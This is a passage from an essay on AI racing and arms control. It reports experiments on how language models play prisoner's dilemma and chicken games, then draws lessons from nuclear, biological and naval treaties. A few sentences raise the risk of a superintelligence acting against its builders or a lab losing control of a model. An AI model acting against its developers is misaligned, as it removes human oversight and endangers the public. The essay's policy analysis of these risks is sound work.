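Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly as game theory predicts. Claude and GPT-5.2, oddly, cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player never should, than in the stag hunt, where cooperating can make sense. Pham and colleagues found similarly large differences among the seven models they tested in a repeated race, so no single figure describes how AI behaves in these situations. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

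The models' choices depended heavily on how the game was described. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas ended in mutual defection. A government that asked a model about a treaty might get different advice if it supplied a table of payoffs instead of describing the danger.

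The researchers also tried to improve the results for six of the models by adding a few sentences to each story. Saying that a respected mediator recommended cooperating raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%, but this told the model what to do, so the gain may mostly reflect obedience. Saying that the other side had signed a binding contract to cooperate raised the share by only three points. That makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where assurance alone is not enough. In chicken, the contract raised crashes from 6% to 38%, because each side learned that the other was going to swerve and often drove straight on.

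Cooperative models also did worse with less cooperative partners. In prisoner's dilemmas, both players cooperated 13 percentage points less often when two different models were paired than when a model played itself. A government whose AI adviser always recommends restraint could be exploited by one whose adviser doesn't.

But each scenario has only two players and lasts one round, so a model can't punish a defector, build a reputation or learn from a mistake. A real adviser would know what the rival had already done before recommending the next move.

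## What earlier arms races and agreements show

Both supporters and critics of racing cite the arms races of the last century. There are only a handful of cases, and writers tend to pick the ones that support their views, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI agreement is to succeed. They can still help us understand why particular races and agreements turned out as they did, and judge whether the same causes apply to AI.

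### Racing against an imagined lead

Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The comparison appeals to supporters of racing because the original project succeeded. The United States set it up in 1942 and tested a bomb three years later.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. This was a reasonable fear because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 German officials concluded that they couldn't finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and kept only a small research effort going. American investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they found in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States dropped two bombs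 on Japan the following August, three months after Germany surrendered.

Starting the atomic bomb project was defensible given what American leaders knew in 1942. But they had no plan for what to do if Germany turned out not to be racing, and by late 1944 the project had other purposes, such as defeating Japan. Its success also helped create a real race. Stalin ordered an all-out effort within weeks of Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists, with help from spies, tested their own bomb in 1949.

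The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, much longer than any current lead in AI, but could not use it to impose its will on Moscow, partly because it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. A supporter of racing could reply that a superintelligence would turn its inventions into weapons much faster. Rivals in AI can also see more of each other's progress. American leaders in 1942 knew almost nothing about the work in German laboratories, whereas anyone today can test the models that Chinese companies release, though not the ones they keep in-house.

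The "missile gap" is a clearer case of a false alarm. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 intercontinental missiles.

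In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty makes the period before AGI arrives the riskiest, because states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The missile gap partly supports Kreps, since satellites ended the scare. But better information didn't end the buildup, which by then had supporters in the armed forces, industry and Congress.

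### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and would inspect all countries. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

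Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission that December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

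Each side had good reasons. The Americans would have given up their only advantage over a much larger Soviet army in return for a promise they couldn't check. The Soviets would have opened their country to inspectors and stopped their own research while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. They also expected most of the authority's members to side with the United States. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. Stalin may not have wanted any agreement, since his own program was well under way.

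Supporters of an international body to control superintelligence cite the Baruch Plan as a missed chance, while skeptics cite it as proof that such schemes fail. Its most relevant problem for AI is the order of concessions. The leader wants controls in place before it gives up its lead, while the follower wants the leader to give up its lead before controls begin. Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China while preserving the American lead has the same problem.

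But China's position is stronger than the Soviet Union's was in 1946, when the Soviets had no atomic bombs to bargain with. China already has models within months of the frontier, so it could offer to slow down an existing program, and China and the United States could take small steps at the same time.

### A ban without inspectors

The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program on its own in 1969. Three years later, it joined the Soviet Union, Britain and others in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

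The Soviet government used the treaty as cover and expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many at a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until scientists from the program defected a decade later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

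The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest historical support for Aschenbrenner's claim that a rival would cheat on an AI treaty. Biology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too, which suggests that a treaty without inspections can't reassure even a country that complies with it.

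However, the Soviet Union gained very little by cheating on the bioweapons ban, because the United States still had nuclear weapons. As Aschenbrenner argues, a country that obeyed a ban on superintelligence would not have that kind of protection against a cheater. But training a frontier model requires far more visible equipment than growing anthrax does, at least for now.

### Limits that held for a time

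The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and is the most successful of the nuclear agreements. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, accepted inspections and got access to civilian nuclear technology. This bargain is the model for the technology-sharing pact between AI rivals. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

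The treaty's success has limits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. Many countries without nuclear weapons also relied on American protection, which made it easier for them to go without a bomb. They increasingly complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain. The conference that reviews the treaty deadlocked over Iran in May 2026, after deadlocking over other regional issues in 2015 and 2022, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

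The NPT mostly kept other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Separate agreements limited the two leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. The first ones, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side and restricted missile defenses. Neither side had to allow inspections, because each could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

The 1972 SALT I agreement limited American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites could not count the warheads inside the missiles, so the agreement left those unlimited. Both countries put several warheads on many of their missiles, and the number of American long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. A cap on large data centers could have a similar effect on AI, because developers that couldn't add chips would put more effort into better algorithms, which outsiders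 can't see.

Later treaties limited warheads and allowed inspections. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026. This is the best evidence that bitter rivals can agree on restraint and verify it. But most of the reduction came after the Cold War, when the rivals had much less reason to race. The two countries also spent more than 25 years building weapons before they agreed on their first limits.

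### Five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best precedent for restraint among several competitors. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction, and naming the ships Britain and Japan should scrap in return. The offer was a real concession because the United States could have outbuilt everyone, although Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships.

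The treaty halted most battleship construction for ten years and fixed how large each fleet of battleships and battlecruisers could be:

| | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

A ratio that looks safe between two navies may look unsafe if a third navy can join either one. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and together they would have outnumbered the United States by 8 to 5, so Washington insisted that the alliance end. Japan then had to consider that it might face both other navies, outnumbered 10 to 3. To compensate Japan, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

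Japan had asked for a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomats' instructions and knew that Japan would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that. He succeeded, but many Japanese officers never accepted the result, and they had another grievance when a former codebreaker published the story in 1931.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit those too, but France and Italy, which were rivals in the Mediterranean, did not. The other three therefore added an escalator clause, which let any of them exceed its limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened it. Britain needed that protection, but the clause also meant that a quarrel between France and Italy could lead to more ships in the Pacific.

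In 1934 Japan demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, and they refused. Japan then gave notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, when the treaty had limited each ship to 35,000.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, the most important weapon of the time, for almost 15 years. That is a good record, especially for a treaty without inspectors. It broke down because Japan would no longer accept permanently inferior status, not because of cheating, although some Italian and Japanese cruisers were secretly over the limit. An AI agreement that preserved the current ranking of countries would have the same weakness, and a country that was catching up quickly might reject it much sooner. A schedule for revising the limits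 could help, but it would give the leader less reason to sign.

### Treaties for two in a world of three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1987, they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They destroyed 2,692 of them, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so the inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads.

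China had never signed the treaty, so it was free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2017, the commander of American forces in the Pacific estimated that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. Russia and the United States had proposed in 2007 that other countries join, without success.

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. The official reason was that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, but American officials also complained that the treaty held them back against China. It is hard to say whether either reason would have been enough alone. The United States tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days after leaving. Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine and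 deployed it to Belarus, according to Kristensen and Korda.

That left New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on 700 missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to DW. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than 50 years, according to the Associated Press (2026).

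China was again a large part of the reason. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that real arms control is impossible without China. China replied that it would not join talks "at this stage", because the two countries with by far the most weapons should cut theirs first. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. Each country thus required another to move first.

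Lavrov's policy is to reciprocate, but Russia and the United States no longer exchange the data that would let each confirm what the other is doing. NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that this loss encourages both to plan for the worst, as the Americans did before 1961. The US Air Force says it is ready to put several warheads on each of its land-based missiles if ordered to, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the administration would be right to give that order. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could win a race to add warheads.

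Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19. Their declaration promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but no limits (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), and it set no date, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

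One hopeful sign was that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the others make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said the same day that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would cut 2,000 weapons. He called the cut "a hard thing", though it would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. On December 5, Lavrov said that returning to the old agreements would hardly be useful, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026).

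### Deterring two rivals at once

Two nuclear powers can deter each other if each has enough weapons that would survive a first strike. With three, each has to consider the possibility that the other two will act together, or that one will stay out of a war and emerge the strongest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, gives these estimates of usable warheads in January 2026:

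| | Warheads | Compared with the other two combined |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 102% |
| United States | 3,700 | 74% |
| China | 620 | 8% |

Three powers can't all have as many weapons as their two rivals combined. Suppose A has at least as many as B and C together, and B has at least as many as A and C together. Adding the two conditions gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C has none. If all three insisted on this standard, none would ever have a reason to stop building.

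A country doesn't need to match its rivals' arsenals if it only wants to deter an attack. If it has 400 warheads on submarines that nobody can find, it can retaliate whether its rivals have 4,000 or 8,000. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1990, when they agreed to give priority to weapons that would survive a first strike. Katzke and Futerman call this the only formal agreement on strategic stability so far. They add that Chinese strategists have a similar idea, "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on mutual vulnerability.

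The number of warheads matters much more to a country that wants to destroy its enemies' weapons before they can launch them, a goal called damage limitation. Suppose China builds 300 new missile silos and the United States wants to aim two warheads at each. The United States then needs 600 more warheads. Russia can't be sure that those 600 are meant to target China, so it adds weapons too, which gives the United States more targets to cover.

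The Pentagon may be giving up part of this goal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to put less emphasis on damage limitation, which could help avoid a larger race with Russia and China. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, said that with nuclear weapons on both sides, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". But the new guidance would also give a bigger role to smaller weapons for regional wars, which may make the first use of a nuclear weapon more likely.

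Three AI powers could coexist in the same way if each were content to be too dangerous to attack, even when it was behind. Nuclear weapons may already provide that security while countries compete over ordinary AI, but they would stop doing so if a superintelligence could find the submarines that carry them. Nobody has suggested an AI equivalent of a hidden submarine.

### How AI differs

Hughes could offer to scrap 30 battleships because his government owned them, whereas private companies own the frontier AI models. Fujimoto and Benz take this point from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A treaty can still cover private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by sending international inspectors to privately owned chemical plants.

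Battleships and missiles cost governments money and earned nothing, so limiting them saved money. That made the Washington treaty popular with taxpayers. AI models bring in revenue long before they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so by the time a limit is necessary, companies, investors and governments will have something to lose from it. Nuclear power was also a commercial product, but improving a reactor doesn't turn it into a bomb.

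Inspectors can count warheads or measure their radiation, but Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable test can detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware or watermarks. This might help with AI weapons, but it wouldn't prevent a civilian lab from losing control of a civilian model.

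Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and verification has worked before under those conditions. Their description could fit a secret government project, but it doesn't fit today's frontier labs, which develop their strongest models with the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers.

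Negotiations also take time. The first US–Soviet limits took two and a half years to negotiate. Meanwhile, the United States began putting several warheads on some of its missiles, which the limits did not stop. An AI agreement that took as long would apply to models several generations newer than those the negotiators had in mind at the start.

The last difference should make restraint easier. A stored warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, but a superintelligence could act against the country that built it. The closest nuclear parallel is the fear, before the first test in 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos could rule that out with calculations, but nobody knows how to do the same for superintelligence.

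This danger would restrain leaders only if they believed in it, and even that may not be enough. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. The leaders of all five recognized nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Xi, Putin and Trump repeated it in Shenzhen but did not agree to any limits on weapons.
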